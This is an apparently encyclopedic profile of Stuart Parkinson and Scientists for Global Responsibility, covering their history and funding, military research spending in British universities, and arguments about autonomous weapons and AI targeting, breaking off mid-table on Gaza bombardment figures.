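# Stuart Parkinson and Scientists for Global Responsibility on military AI and autonomous weapons

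## Who Stuart Parkinson is and what he has written about military AI

Stuart Parkinson is a British campaigner and former climate modeller. Since 2003 he has been executive director of Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR), a small membership organisation that promotes what it calls ethical science and technology. In reports and lectures over two decades, he has mainly argued that military funding steers research towards offensive weapons and away from problems such as poverty and climate change. He extends the argument to artificial intelligence (AI), which in his view leads to weapons that choose their own targets, faster targeting in general and a greater risk of nuclear war.

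AI is still a small part of his work. He was the second author of SGR's only report on AI, which is 13 pages long. Most of his other comments on the subject are in lecture slides and articles about British defence and research policy. Other people wrote SGR's main articles about autonomous weapons.

### Career

Parkinson studied physics and electronic engineering as an undergraduate. He worked on military projects during an industrial placement, and according to the biography on Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Staff and Directors* page, this made him question the ethics of the career ahead of him. He then completed a doctorate at Lancaster University on the mathematical modelling of global climate change. After that he worked at the University of Surrey's Centre for Environmental Strategy, mainly on climate and energy policy. In those years he was also an expert reviewer for the Intergovernmental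 Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, and advised British negotiators at the UN climate convention. He spent a year at the campaign group Friends of the Earth, co-ordinating work on the link between environmental problems and social injustice. He had volunteered on SGR's national committee for five years before he took over the organisation.

Parkinson trained as an engineer and has some inside experience of military work, though only as a student. His research career was in climate and energy, not in robotics, machine learning or the law of war. His work on military budgets and carbon accounts is close to his own field, but on autonomous weapons he is better read as an informed critic of policy than as a technical specialist.

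The placement seems to have influenced what he did next. Parkinson and Vanessa Spedding edited a series of ethical careers guides that SGR produced from 1999 for young scientists and engineers, including one on the arms industry. In a history of its first 20 years, Scientists for Global Responsibility (2012) reported that readers had taken more than 33,000 copies.

SGR's undated staff page lists Parkinson as executive director, but he may not hold the post much longer. In autumn 2026 SGR advertised on its *Vacancies* page for a new executive director, at 15 hours a week, and planned interviews for the week of 23 November. The advertisement does not include a reason for the change.

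### Scientists for Global Responsibility

SGR grew out of the anti-nuclear movement of the 1980s. In 1981 Mike Pentz, a professor of physics at the Open University, placed an advertisement in *New Scientist* for a conference to found a scientists' organisation against nuclear war. The conference drew more than 100 people and led to Scientists Against Nuclear Arms, which published briefings disputing the government's account of what a nuclear attack would do. In June 1992, after the Cold War ended, it merged with Electronics and Computing for Peace and Psychologists for Peace to form SGR. A society of architects and engineers joined in 2005. Philip Webber, a physicist who co-wrote a best-selling book on the effects of a nuclear attack on London, has chaired or co-chaired SGR for all but about two years of its existence.

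SGR accurately describes itself as part of the campaign that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, though it was one partner among hundreds. The prize went to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental organisations from more than 100 countries, for publicising the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and working for a treaty to prohibit them, as Hijazi (2017) reported for the American broadcaster PBS. In its press release *SGR welcomes award of Nobel Peace Prize 2017* (2017), SGR credited Webber, not Parkinson, with leading its nuclear work. Webber and his co-publishers presented some of that work at the intergovernmental conferences that preceded the treaty. The prize is decent evidence of SGR's standing on nuclear disarmament, but it has no bearing on whether Parkinson is right about AI.

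SGR belongs to a comparable coalition on autonomous weapons, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Scientists for Global Responsibility (2024) lists this affiliation alongside ICAN, but says SGR does not necessarily endorse all its partners' views. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022), by Parkinson and Webber, had already included help for campaigners against lethal autonomous weapons among the year's activities.

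*Our policy on sources of funding* (2024) bars Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) from taking money from armed forces, defence ministries and companies that earn a large fraction of their income from weapons or other military equipment. It excludes fossil fuel companies on the same terms. SGR's funders have included charitable trusts, such as the Marmot Charitable Trust and the Martin Ryle Trust, and a few political bodies, among them The Left in the European Parliament. The policy helps SGR avoid the conflict of interest it criticises in universities. SGR is still not neutral and does not claim to be, since it accepts money only from organisations whose activities fit its values.

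SGR's budget is small. In the year to February 2026 it took in £80,828, more than two thirds of it in grants, and finished with 562 members and supporters, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). In 2017 it had put its membership at about 750. Most of the grant money was for projects on military carbon emissions, military involvement in science education, the carbon footprint of sport, and sustainable food. None of the listed project grants was for AI. In an organisation this small, the grants probably explain much of what its director writes about.

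SGR publishes an annual journal, *Responsible Science*, which replaced its newsletter in 2019 and comes with membership. Parkinson is one of its editors, and his two articles that touch on military AI, from 2021 and 2022, both appeared there. Because he helps edit the journal and his own organisation publishes it, there is reason to check the articles' claims against outside sources. His work on research funding has appeared more widely, in *The Guardian*, *New Scientist* and a chapter in an academic handbook.

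### From a remote-controlled drone to an autonomous weapon

Arguments about military AI depend on how much a machine does before a person steps in. An armed drone illustrates the range. In the simplest case, a pilot on the ground flies the drone over a radio or satellite link, watches the video, decides that a vehicle is a target and fires. With an autopilot, the drone follows its route alone, but the pilot still finds the target and fires. Software can also search the video and mark vehicles that look military, leaving the operator to approve or reject each one. With a small change to the program, the drone attacks whatever it has marked unless the operator stops it in time. Finally, the operator can send the drone to an area with a description of what to hit, such as radar stations, and leave it to find, select and attack them, with the radio link switched off if necessary.

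A drone used in this final way is a lethal autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* gives a similar definition, with AI identifying the target, and describes such weapons as already causing daily casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. States dispute the exact wording. They can do so because of cases like the drone with a veto, where an operator who has four seconds to cancel an attack formally keeps the decision but may not have it in practice.

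Human control requires that a person understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has applied much the same test. According to Common Dreams, he wants international law to ban machines that select a target and take a life "without human control and judgment". Someone who approves a strike without knowing why the software proposed it has decided on it and can be made to answer for it, but does not meet the requirement because they hardly understand it.

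That problem arises even with weapons that are not autonomous. An AI targeting system is software that proposes targets from surveillance data for people to approve or reject. It can run in a headquarters, where it sorts through aerial images and phone records and lists targets for the crews of ordinary aircraft. Because people approve the targets, a ban on autonomous weapons might not cover such a system, even when it lists targets faster than anyone can check them.

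Parkinson starts with who pays for the research and what the weapons are for. Dual-use research has both civilian and military applications. Methods for recognising objects in images can help to find a tumour in a scan or a tank in a field, so a laboratory may contribute to a weapon without meaning to build one. In *The military influence on UK science and technology*, slides for a July 2023 conference organised by the charity Action on Armed Violence, Parkinson (2023) named long-range force projection as a key British capability and noted the government's emphasis on "emerging" technology. Force projection is the ability to use military power far from one's own territory, and a long-range armed drone serves it whether a person or a program picks the target. His objections therefore do not depend on AI and would not end with a rule that kept a human operator in place.

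### Who wrote what

Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) was publishing on robotic weapons long before its AI report. Under *AI & robotics*, SGR lists one report and twelve articles as its main outputs, and Parkinson wrote none of the articles. The earliest is a 2007 piece on robotics and the military by Chris Langley, SGR's researcher on military funding. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, wrote about robots at war in 2008 and the ethics of automating warfare in 2012. David Hookes wrote about armed drones between those two articles. In 2015 Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, discussed how to intervene against the "rise" of the lethal autonomous weapon. In 2019 the journal ran articles by Peter Burt on autonomous weapons in the air and John Finney on the prospects of robotic warfare.

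Two more articles examined the role of British universities, the subject closest to Parkinson's own. Leyla Manthorpe Rizatepe asked in 2021 whether universities were being drawn into developing autonomous weapons, and Nico Edwards returned to the question in 2023. Edwards, a doctoral researcher and SGR director, has since collected material at the London arms fair DSEI on how companies market autonomous weapons. People who cite "SGR" on killer robots are usually citing one of these writers.

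The report *Artificial intelligence* (Simms and Parkinson, 2018) came out in November 2018 and covers autonomous weapons and accidental nuclear war alongside driverless cars, online privacy and unemployment. The credit reads "Written by Andrew Simms with Dr Stuart Parkinson". Simms, SGR's assistant director, has a background in political economy. Parkinson calls him the lead author in *Autonomous weapons, driverless cars and friendly spies in the home* (2019), a summary of the conference at which SGR launched the report.

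Parkinson has played a larger part in work on military influence over research. He gave 13 of the 18 main presentations listed for Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Military influence project* and co-wrote or edited four of the five reports. He is known for this work, and he writes about AI as part of it.

In a May article on security policy after Brexit, Parkinson (2021) gave robotic and nuclear weapons as examples of the high-tech equipment that Britain was buying while it cut overseas aid. A year later, in *Militarising research*, Parkinson (2022) asked whether the government's ambition to make Britain a "science superpower" was a smokescreen for military and economic priorities in research. In September 2024 he gave a talk on the flaws in military claims that new weapons technologies will markedly reduce civilian casualties or environmental damage. In October 2025 he spoke at SGR's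 conference on "polluter and cyber elites", where he discussed militarisation as one of three concerns, along with energy use and deregulation. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Presentations* page has summaries of both talks.

Parkinson's slides show which subjects he raised, but he gave much of the reasoning aloud, so a critic who attacks a bullet point may be attacking something he went on to qualify. His two articles are a better guide to what he thinks, but they are older than the slides. Both predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the surge of interest in AI that followed.

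### What he has written since 2025

Parkinson's recent output is mostly about military carbon emissions. In September 2025 he published a review of 11 studies of how rising military spending affects the climate, which he summarised in *Military spending surge is critical threat to climate* (Parkinson, 2025). The review concluded that if NATO members raise military spending to their new target of 3.5% of GDP, they are likely to add about 132 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, more than Chile emits within its borders. A second report, in November, found that almost all official figures on military emissions include only a small fraction of the true footprint.

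Parkinson kept to the theme in the second half of 2026. In July he spoke to a climate group in Aberdeen. His slides, *The global surge in military spending and military carbon emissions* (Parkinson, 2026), list SGR's concerns as climate change, militarism in science and technology, military emissions and nuclear weapons, but do not list AI separately. That summer he wrote for the network Rethinking Security about how arms spending outweighs the armed forces' attempts to cut their emissions. His September presentation, *Military climate strategies* (Parkinson, 2026), covered the same ground. For SGR's conference on 14 October, *Official Disinformation* (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2026), he chose as his topic how large corporations distort the public's view of the world.

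Parkinson's colleagues and guest contributors have also written about AI, mostly about its civilian side. Scientists for Global Responsibility's (SGR's) *News* page for 2026 includes articles by Philip Inglesant on the AI industry's spending and data centres, in March, and by Simms on the shared interests of the fossil fuel and information industries, in April. *Are we in the Intelligence Age?* (Parr, 2026), listed there in September, discusses the obstacles to making AI a force for good. James Parr runs a technology company and is not on SGR's staff.

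Parkinson co-wrote one statement on military AI in this period. In the summary of SGR's annual report, issued in July 2026, he and the co-chairs, Webber and Jan Maskell, wrote that the rapid rise of AI was helping to fuel environmental and social problems, including "human rights abuses in war". They named no army, weapon or incident. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross called for binding rules on autonomous weapons ahead of talks in Geneva in November. SGR's news page for August and September lists no response from Parkinson.

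## How military money shapes British research, and what scientists should do

SGR uses the term "militarisation of science" for the growing influence of armed forces and arms companies on what scientists study and who pays them. Parkinson concedes that military money is a small percentage of British universities' income, but he thinks it matters because it goes to the few departments whose research weapons depend on.

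### How the money reaches universities

British universities get little of their military funding directly from the Ministry of Defence. Parkinson (2017), in *The Militarisation of Science and Technology in the UK*, estimated that in 2015 the ministry paid arms companies about £1.6bn for research and development but gave universities only a few million pounds directly. He estimated that the companies passed about £200m on to universities. This last figure matters most to his argument but is the least certain, because no official statistics exist and he reused estimates that SGR had made between 2005 and 2008. In his July 2023 talk, Parkinson said only that universities received hundreds of millions of pounds a year and that a major increase was under way.

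Some military sponsors are easy to identify, such as the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads and funds fellowships for leading academics in subjects that interest it. Others are less obvious because the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a civilian funder, runs joint schemes with military laboratories, so its grants can also reflect a military sponsor's priorities.

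In *The growing military involvement in UK universities*, Parkinson (2021) argued that military sponsors concentrate on engineering, computing and physics, and that those departments supply them with qualified recruits. He thought that researchers build sympathetic professional relationships with their funders, and that nobody in that setting encourages ethical questions. Two years later he added that universities disclose too little about the funding.

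Recruitment is the best supported part of this account, because the government openly pursues it. In September 2025 it announced the Defence Universities Alliance, a network of universities publicly committed to working with the Ministry of Defence and the arms industry. The minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that one aim is to encourage more skilled graduates to consider defence careers, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026).

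There is also American evidence on professional ties. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) describes a study by Widder and colleagues of the US Department of Defense's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023. Even for basic research, supposedly done with no particular use in mind, the department's criteria could include long-term relationships with university researchers or training students for the defence workforce.

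The claim about ethics is harder to establish. In his slides, Parkinson doesn't compare attitudes in departments with and without military funding. Even if he found a difference, it might exist only because researchers who already approve of military work are more likely to apply for the money.

He also says it is very hard to find a British university that takes no military funding. The evidence comes from a series of reports by SGR and its allies. Parkinson and Webber edited SGR's first, Chris Langley's *Soldiers in the Laboratory* (2005), which covered 29 universities. Langley wrote another on careers in 2006, then joined Parkinson and Webber to write *More Soldiers in the Laboratory* (2007) and *Behind Closed Doors* (2008). The 2008 report is the best basis for generalising about universities because it used a random sample, though the sample included only 16 universities and is now 18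 years old. In 2014 the Nuclear Information Service, a research group, found that the Atomic Weapons Establishment alone funded 53 universities.

### What *Offensive Insecurity* counted

*Offensive Insecurity* (2013), by Parkinson, Barnaby Pace and Webber, examined the government's whole military research budget. They used freedom of information requests to ask the Ministry of Defence and five other departments what they had spent on each research and development (R&D) project. They labelled the military programmes offensive, defensive or general. For the three financial years from 2008 to 2011, they reported total military R&D spending of £5.4bn and classed 76% of it as offensive, 12% as defensive and 12% as general.

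Drones took at least £195m, about 3.6% of the total, and most of the drone money was spent in the first year. The sum includes two experimental aircraft, Mantis and Taranis, but does not separate research on autonomy from the rest. Nuclear weapons systems cost five times as much, at an average of £327m a year (Parkinson, 2014, *UK nuclear weapons R&D spending*). Strike planes and attack helicopters also cost much more than drones.

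The percentages seem to describe £3.8bn of spending, not the £5.4bn total that appears beside them in Parkinson's 2017 slides. About £500m a year of the ministry's spending was missing from the programme data, and the ministry never adequately explained why, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Appendix A1. Frascati classification of research and development*, which accompanies the report. The programmes listed there, with nuclear warheads added, come to £3.8bn, and the offensive ones make up about 75% of that. The offensive share of the full £5.4bn would be about 53% if none of the missing money was offensive and about 82% if all of it was.

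The other two percentages are probably wrong. The programmes labelled defensive add up to about 6% of the documented spending, and the general ones to about 19%. Swapping the defensive and general totals for 2008-09 roughly reproduces the published 12% and 12%, so the authors may have transposed them. The mistake worked against their case, since it doubled the defensive share.

A bigger problem is that the authors themselves decided what counts as offensive, drawing on military and academic literature. Parkinson equates "offensive" with a major role in force projection. By that test, the A400M transport aircraft and the Typhoon fighter are both offensive, although the Typhoon also guards British airspace. Not every label leans that way, however, as the authors classed artillery as "general". Removing Typhoon, long-range air-to-air missiles and transport aircraft from the offensive category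 cuts its share of documented spending to about 59%. Someone who believes in nuclear deterrence might also remove the warheads, the submarines and their reactors, which would leave about a third.

The 76% figure is a reasonable estimate of the share of documented research that went into forces that can operate far from Britain. It does not show whether those forces exist to attack or to deter, which is what Parkinson and the government disagree about.

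### Whether civilian science paid for the increase

In July 2023 Parkinson argued that the government was taking money "directly" from civilian science, and especially from overseas aid, to fund the military. He pointed to a £768m rise in government spending on military research in 2021-22 and a £748m fall in spending on civilian research, including a £331m cut to research for overseas development.

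Both totals are correct and come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) publication *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2023). But a rise and a fall of similar size do not show that money was transferred, and each has another explanation. The ONS attributes the military rise to the 2020 Spending Review, which ringfenced £6.6bn for military research over four years. Parkinson's slide calls this extra spending, but it was a minimum total, as he had correctly written in 2022.

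Civilian R&D spending had been unusually high the previous year. The science minister, George Freeman, blamed the fall on the end of emergency Covid research and of a one-time £300m investment in laboratories, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2023). A minister has an interest in an innocent explanation, but the Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research funding, also mentioned the Covid money in its *Fall in UK Government R&D spending in 2021* (2023).

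Parkinson has the better case on aid research. CaSE put the cut to aid research at £256m and attributed it to the government's decision to reduce the aid budget. Ministers said the pandemic had forced the reduction, as in a reply quoted in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Winchester asks about impact of research funding cuts* (2021), but they still chose to cut aid while protecting military research. But even on Parkinson's higher figure, aid accounts for less than half of the fall in civilian research funding.

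Civilian research spending stopped shrinking and grew alongside military research spending, which suggests that the military budget was not growing at its expense. The changes below, in cash terms, come from the 2023 bulletin, the Office for National Statistics' *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2024) and the Office's later releases.

| Financial year | Change in military research | Change in civilian research |
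|---|---|---|
| 2021-22 | +£768m | −£748m |
| 2022-23 | +£217m | +£1.3bn |
| 2023-24 | +£594m | +£943m |
| 2024-25 | +£426m | about +£1.7bn, including payments to European programmes |

The Office for National Statistics' latest bulletin, *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2026), puts military research at £3.1bn of the £20.4bn total in 2024-25.

A more modest version of Parkinson's claim is well supported. The ministry's share of government research spending almost doubled, from 8.3% in 2019 to 16% in 2024, according to Rathbone (2026), in *Government R&D expenditure grows as the balance shifts*. Civilian science has not lost money overall, but it has received a smaller share of the growth than it might have. A later government cut aid to pay for defence, which Wonkhe, a higher education policy site, called absurd. Parkinson had described this kind of trade, although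 the cut concerned aid as a whole and not research.

Comparisons with the years before 2019 are unreliable. Figures on Parallel Parliament show that the ministry's reported research spending fell from £1,647m in 2018-19 to £1,017m a year later, after a review changed how the ministry compiled the numbers. The statisticians cannot estimate the effect on earlier years, so the £5.4bn in *Offensive Insecurity* may be too high by current rules. Parkinson's complaint about transparency is fair. CaSE's *Departmental R&D budgets* (2025) also reported difficulty assessing what the ministry spends on research.

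### Autonomous systems and campus protest

Parkinson relies on a 2022 study by the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for information on university research on autonomous weapons. The campaign identified 65 research programmes at 13 institutions, including Imperial College London, Oxford, Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The funders included the arms companies BAE Systems, Thales and MBDA, the US Office of Naval Research and two civilian public bodies.

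As Parkinson quotes it, the study counted programmes whose outputs are "at risk" of becoming part of autonomous weapons or of helping their development, "even if indirectly". Much dual-use research on civilian drones could meet this broad criterion. The 65 programmes are therefore research that a weapons developer might use, and the number should not be quoted as a count of weapons projects. It would be more informative to know which sponsors had rights to the results, or had tested them on military equipment. Parkinson notes that the research is often not classified, so critics can inspect it, as can any army that wants to use it.

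The study is not evidence of growth either. Parkinson's 2021 slides list an earlier study by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, which covered 12 universities in 2018.

Laura Shewan, who campaigns for SGR on the militarisation of science education, wrote its most recent account of universities and the arms industry, *Disciplining dissent* (Shewan, 2025). She argues that universities short of money turn to arms companies for income and for jobs to offer their students. Companies such as BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and Raytheon, she says, use placements, grants, careers fairs and sponsorship to gain access to students' and researchers' work. She draws on Campaign Against Arms Trade's *Weaponising Universities* (2024), which calls the arrangement a "military-industrial-academic complex". She also says arms funding breaches universities' duty to provide a public benefit, but cites no legal ruling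 for this.

Much of Shewan's evidence is about protest. King's College, Cambridge, promised to sell £2.2m of investments in arms companies after staff and students voted for it in May 2025. Other universities resisted. She reports that Glasgow, Loughborough and Heriot-Watt agreed to monitor student societies' social media for signs of protest against firms supplying the Israeli military, and that Cardiff moved a careers fair online at BAE's request. In October police arrested three students at a fair in Leeds.

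These cases are better evidence that universities discourage ethical questions than anything in Parkinson's slides. But they are selected examples, and they show how managers treat protesters, which may be quite different from how a laboratory chooses its projects. Some universities describe a more open approach. The University of Bristol's *Relationships with organisations operating in the defence sector* promises clear labels on defence employers and space for peaceful protest at careers events. But universities have rarely defended the partnerships in public. Jess Lister of the consultancy Public First, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Will defence research throw a lifeline to UK universities?*, said no institution had really been willing to explain its thinking. RUSI's *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?* reports that critics of the alliance want members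 to publish the minutes of their decisions to join.

### Whether to refuse military money

In April 2022 Parkinson called on more scientists and engineers to refuse to work on military-funded programmes, and on scientific bodies to support those who do. He argued mainly that military research feeds arms races in nuclear and robotic technology, contributes to human rights abuses in places such as Yemen, and diverts expertise from poverty and climate change.

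He was more tentative about institutions. In 2023 he asked whether there should be a presumption against military funding of academic research, with exceptions only under specific public benefit criteria, or whether universities should refuse all of it, as SGR does. With a presumption, a university could still take the ministry's money to develop a treatment for burns, which SGR's rule would forbid.

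Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, holds nearly the opposite view. He calls defence work a "fundamental responsibility" of universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Defence work a 'fundamental responsibility' of universities*, and says he respects colleagues' moral reservations but does not share them. There are good reasons for this view, since anyone who expects an army to protect them relies on the work of engineers, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the need for protection hard to dismiss.

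Parkinson can answer that most British military research serves force projection and that tackling poverty and climate change would do more for security. But his advice to individuals covers every military-funded programme, including the surface-to-air missiles that *Offensive Insecurity* labels defensive. An engineer who accepted the report's figures would have a reason to refuse work on a strike plane, but not on air defence. To rule out both, Parkinson has to argue that military money draws a department towards the arms industry whatever research it pays for, and he has little evidence for that.

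Military research also has civilian benefits. Satellite navigation is a familiar example of dual-use technology, and Wired-Gov's *Research and development (R&D) for UK defence* (2026), a parliamentary briefing, mentions it alongside drones. But a government that wants civilian benefits could pay for civilian research directly, and Parkinson's comparison with renewable energy suggests that Britain funds too little of it. In 2021 the state spent about 16 times as much on military research as on renewables, though he acknowledges that industry funds much of the latter. His proposed presumption allows for the civilian benefits of military research reasonably well, because a project with a clear public benefit could qualify as an exception.

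Refusing military work might achieve something within Britain, because engineers who refuse may be difficult to replace, especially if many refuse together. Wired-Gov reports shortages of skilled workers, particularly for jobs that need advanced security clearance. But if British engineers refuse and Russian engineers do not, each additional refusal leaves Britain weaker without restraining Russia. Parkinson would need to explain how restraint could spread abroad, because a personal boycott does not spread it.

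Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, two AI researchers in Montreal, also recommend refusing military funding, but they start from the researcher's position rather than from national budgets. They borrow the scholar Michael Rothberg's idea of an "implicated subject", someone who contributes to or benefits from a harmful system without controlling it or doing the harm directly. A computer scientist who improves object recognition on a military grant fits the description even if she never sees a weapon. The term is meant to make people look for what they can change, not to assign guilt. Researchers on something like the 65 programmes may be several steps away from any weapon, and this idea explains their responsibility better than Parkinson does.

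The Montreal paper also takes more account of how refusing military money can harm researchers. Tenured professors have more influence over funding than early-career researchers, and international students may run greater risks if they protest. The paper advises researchers who cannot avoid military money to examine how their work serves military aims and consider ways to "sabotage" those aims collectively, which goes well beyond Parkinson's call to refuse. As an example of successful pressure, it cites the Google employees who persuaded the company not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to interpret drone images, but it adds that Google later signed a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government and military.

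Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia do not discuss whether researchers may help a country defend itself, or what happens if others take over the work. They say they believe that killing a person is always a profound and irreparable harm, which may be enough for a pacifist. Anyone who accepts killing in self-defence has to ask what a particular weapon is for. *Offensive Insecurity* at least attempts to answer that question, though its labels are doubtful.

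## The case against autonomous weapons and AI targeting

SGR opposes all lethal autonomous weapons, whatever their purpose. In their 2018 report on AI, Simms and Parkinson called for a ban on developing or deploying them, for attack or defence, and wanted the British government to support it through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Their argument is little more than a page long and leaves out steps, some of which other people have supplied.

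### The 2018 report's arguments

Simms and Parkinson argue that new weapons are promoted as a way to win quickly but end up lengthening wars. In 2014 the Pentagon announced a plan to keep its military lead through big data, autonomous systems and robotics, with the promise of "clean" and "precise" force. Simms and Parkinson compare this with earlier predictions that proved badly wrong. Before the First World War, strategists expected railways and quick-firing artillery to make wars short, and advocates of bombing later expected air raids to bring a rapid surrender. The two also blame Western overconfidence in technology for helping to prolong the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

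These cases show that generals often expect too much of a new weapon, but not that the weapon made the war longer. The list also leaves out the 1991 Gulf War, which an American-led coalition with new precision weapons won in about six weeks. A long war is not always the worse outcome either, since for Ukraine the alternative may have been a quick defeat. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that cheap, precise systems that use AI allow far smaller militaries to hold their own.

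The argument about proliferation is stronger. Simms and Parkinson expect a global trade in small, cheap armed drones, whose buyers would include despotic governments and armed groups. They imagine a drone that uses facial recognition to assassinate people, and a car bomb that explodes when the crowd around it is thickest. But armed groups already fly drones by remote control, and Simms and Parkinson don't explain in the report why removing the pilot would make the drones much more dangerous.

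Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that if every drone needs a pilot, the number of pilots limits the size of an attack (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Without pilots, a few people could launch as many drones as they could afford, perhaps tens of thousands. Russell imagined that each might cost as little as a landmine, about £6. That seems too low for something with motors, a camera and a processor, but the argument would hold at a much higher price.

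Simms and Parkinson also warn that enemies could hack friendly drones, with unpredictable effects, and that someone could program drones to attack particular groups, with high error rates. The report's only figures on such errors come from police trials of facial recognition, in which 98% of the Metropolitan Police's matches were false. That is partly because few people in any crowd are wanted, and the software is now old. Better software would weaken the objection about errors but make it easier to attack a group deliberately. Russell feared weapons that could accurately select victims by ethnicity, gender or age.

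Simms and Parkinson's last argument is about responsibility. They think AI lets powerful people distance themselves from what they do, and they compare this to the failures that followed when governments contracted out care homes and security. In their view, handing such choices to AI risks "institutionalising a form of sociopathy".

The law may not let a commander escape responsibility in this way. A peer on the committee told Russell that nobody had been prosecuted for a drone attack on a wedding in Afghanistan because the bar for proving a war crime was so high, and asked whether AI would change that. Russell assumed that the commander had made an honest mistake. Someone who launched a machine known to be incapable of telling civilians from soldiers would be in a worse legal position, because they would have deliberately used an indiscriminate weapon. The bigger problem may be that no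 court can reach the person responsible. Cole and Wilkinson write that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine. A Ukrainian court is unlikely to get hold of whoever sent it.

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch makes a better version of the objection. At a 2025 meeting in Westminster, she argued that machines lack the judgement to apply the laws of war, according to UNA-UK, a charity that campaigns in support of the United Nations. One of those laws, proportionality, forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Russell also doubted that anyone could build a machine to judge proportionality reliably, or design a laboratory test for it, because the answer depends so much on the wider military situation.

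### From proliferation to a ban

The report justifies a ban on autonomous weapons by comparing them with weapons that states have already given up. The United States used chemicals such as Agent Orange in Vietnam but later supported the treaty against chemical weapons. Simms and Parkinson, citing the physicist Max Tegmark, say this was partly because American officials had come to see such weapons as a "poor man's weapon of mass destruction", more useful to their enemies than to themselves. Agent Orange is an awkward example, since American forces sprayed it to strip forests of leaves, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If autonomous weapons are also cheap and easy to copy, powerful states would do better to stop everyone, including themselves, from having them.

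This only works if a ban can keep the weapons from armed groups, which do not sign treaties. Russell thought it could. He conceded that nobody can stop the software from spreading, but argued that a ban would apply to the physical weapons, and that a factory producing millions of armed drones would be hard to hide. A group such as Islamic State could still convert small numbers of civilian drones, but he thought it would gain nothing by making them autonomous, because human pilots were more effective. Autonomous drones now cause casualties every day in Ukraine, so that last judgement may be out of date.

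Russell supported a ban but not Parkinson's advice to refuse military work. He told the peers that people whose taxes pay for soldiers to risk their lives can hardly claim to be acting morally if they won't help to keep those soldiers safe. He argued mainly against small weapons aimed at people and said that the arguments about submarines and fighter aircraft were different, whereas the ban in the 2018 report isn't limited to small weapons aimed at people.

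The report quotes the comparison with blinding weapons from a letter by researchers who were boycotting a South Korean university over its work on AI weapons. They pointed out that states had banned blinding lasers and could likewise "simply decide not to develop" autonomous weapons. That hope was reasonable in 2018, but states gave up very little when they banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies relied on them. A ban on autonomous weapons would now require armies to give up something they use in battle.

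The comparison with chemical weapons has a similar weakness, because it depends on the strongest states deciding that autonomous weapons help their enemies more than themselves. The United States and Russia evidently do not believe this, since both opposed binding rules in November 2026.

### The survey of SGR's supporters

For the same report, SGR asked its members and supporters to rate the chances of "things going badly wrong" with three uses of AI. For autonomous weapons, 97% chose medium or high, compared with 84% for driverless cars and 82% for digital assistants. According to the endnotes, 82 people responded, so the gap between weapons and cars was 11 people. The charts appear to show a wider gap in high ratings alone, with 89% for weapons and no more than 51% for cars.

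Simms and Parkinson call the poll an "expert sounding", which is generous. SGR did not report how many respondents worked on AI. About 70 of the respondents were SGR members, just under a tenth of its membership at the time. They had joined an organisation that campaigns against the military misuse of science, and they chose to answer a questionnaire on AI. One mentioned belonging to a committee to ban autonomous weapons.

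A sample like this can't show what scientists in general or even SGR's members think, or how likely a disaster is. The comparison between weapons and cars is more useful than either percentage, because the same people answered both questions. It suggests that SGR's most engaged supporters were worried most about weapons, rather than simply hostile to all AI. Even that is vague, because "badly wrong" could have meant a malfunction, deliberate misuse or an arms race.

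### Why precision may not save civilians

Six years later Parkinson made a different argument, which applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous. In *Future War*, his slides for a workshop in Belfast, Parkinson (2024) called "precision warfare" a myth. He noted that a Hellfire, a small guided missile, is likely to injure people up to 20 metres away, and a 2,000lb bomb up to 350 metres away, whether or not it is guided. Guided weapons cost from twice to more than a hundred times as much as unguided bombs, so armies use both. Even light cloud can make a laser-guided bomb miss its target. Fighters who face accurate weapons may also hide among civilians.

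He argues that over-confidence in AI targeting can lead an army to use more weapons, with no reduction in civilian casualties. He gave no figures, but for example, if an air force carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of two civilians each, 200 civilians die. A new targeting system then halves the deaths per strike, but commanders trust it and order 300 strikes, which kill 300 civilians. With three times as many strikes, total deaths fall only if deaths per strike fall by more than two thirds.

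Elsewhere in the slides, Parkinson makes the same argument about fuel, that more efficient equipment can lead armies to use more energy overall. Neither effect is inevitable. With weapons, it depends on commanders ordering strikes they would not have ordered without the new system. If they would have bombed the same targets with cruder weapons, precision saves lives.

### The Gaza example

Parkinson's main example is the Israeli bombardment of Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. He notes that the Israeli military used an AI targeting system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), which it claimed would reduce civilian casualties. According to his slide, in the first 35 days the military hit three times as many targets a day as in earlier bombardments, and more than 12,000 civilians died.

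The tripling holds up. It comes from an article for SGR's journal by Webber and Parkinson (2023), who used Israeli military figures.

| Israeli bombardment of Gaza | Targets hit | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 150 |
| 2012 | 1,500 | 8 | 190 |
| 2014 | 5,250–6,250 | 51 | 100–120 |
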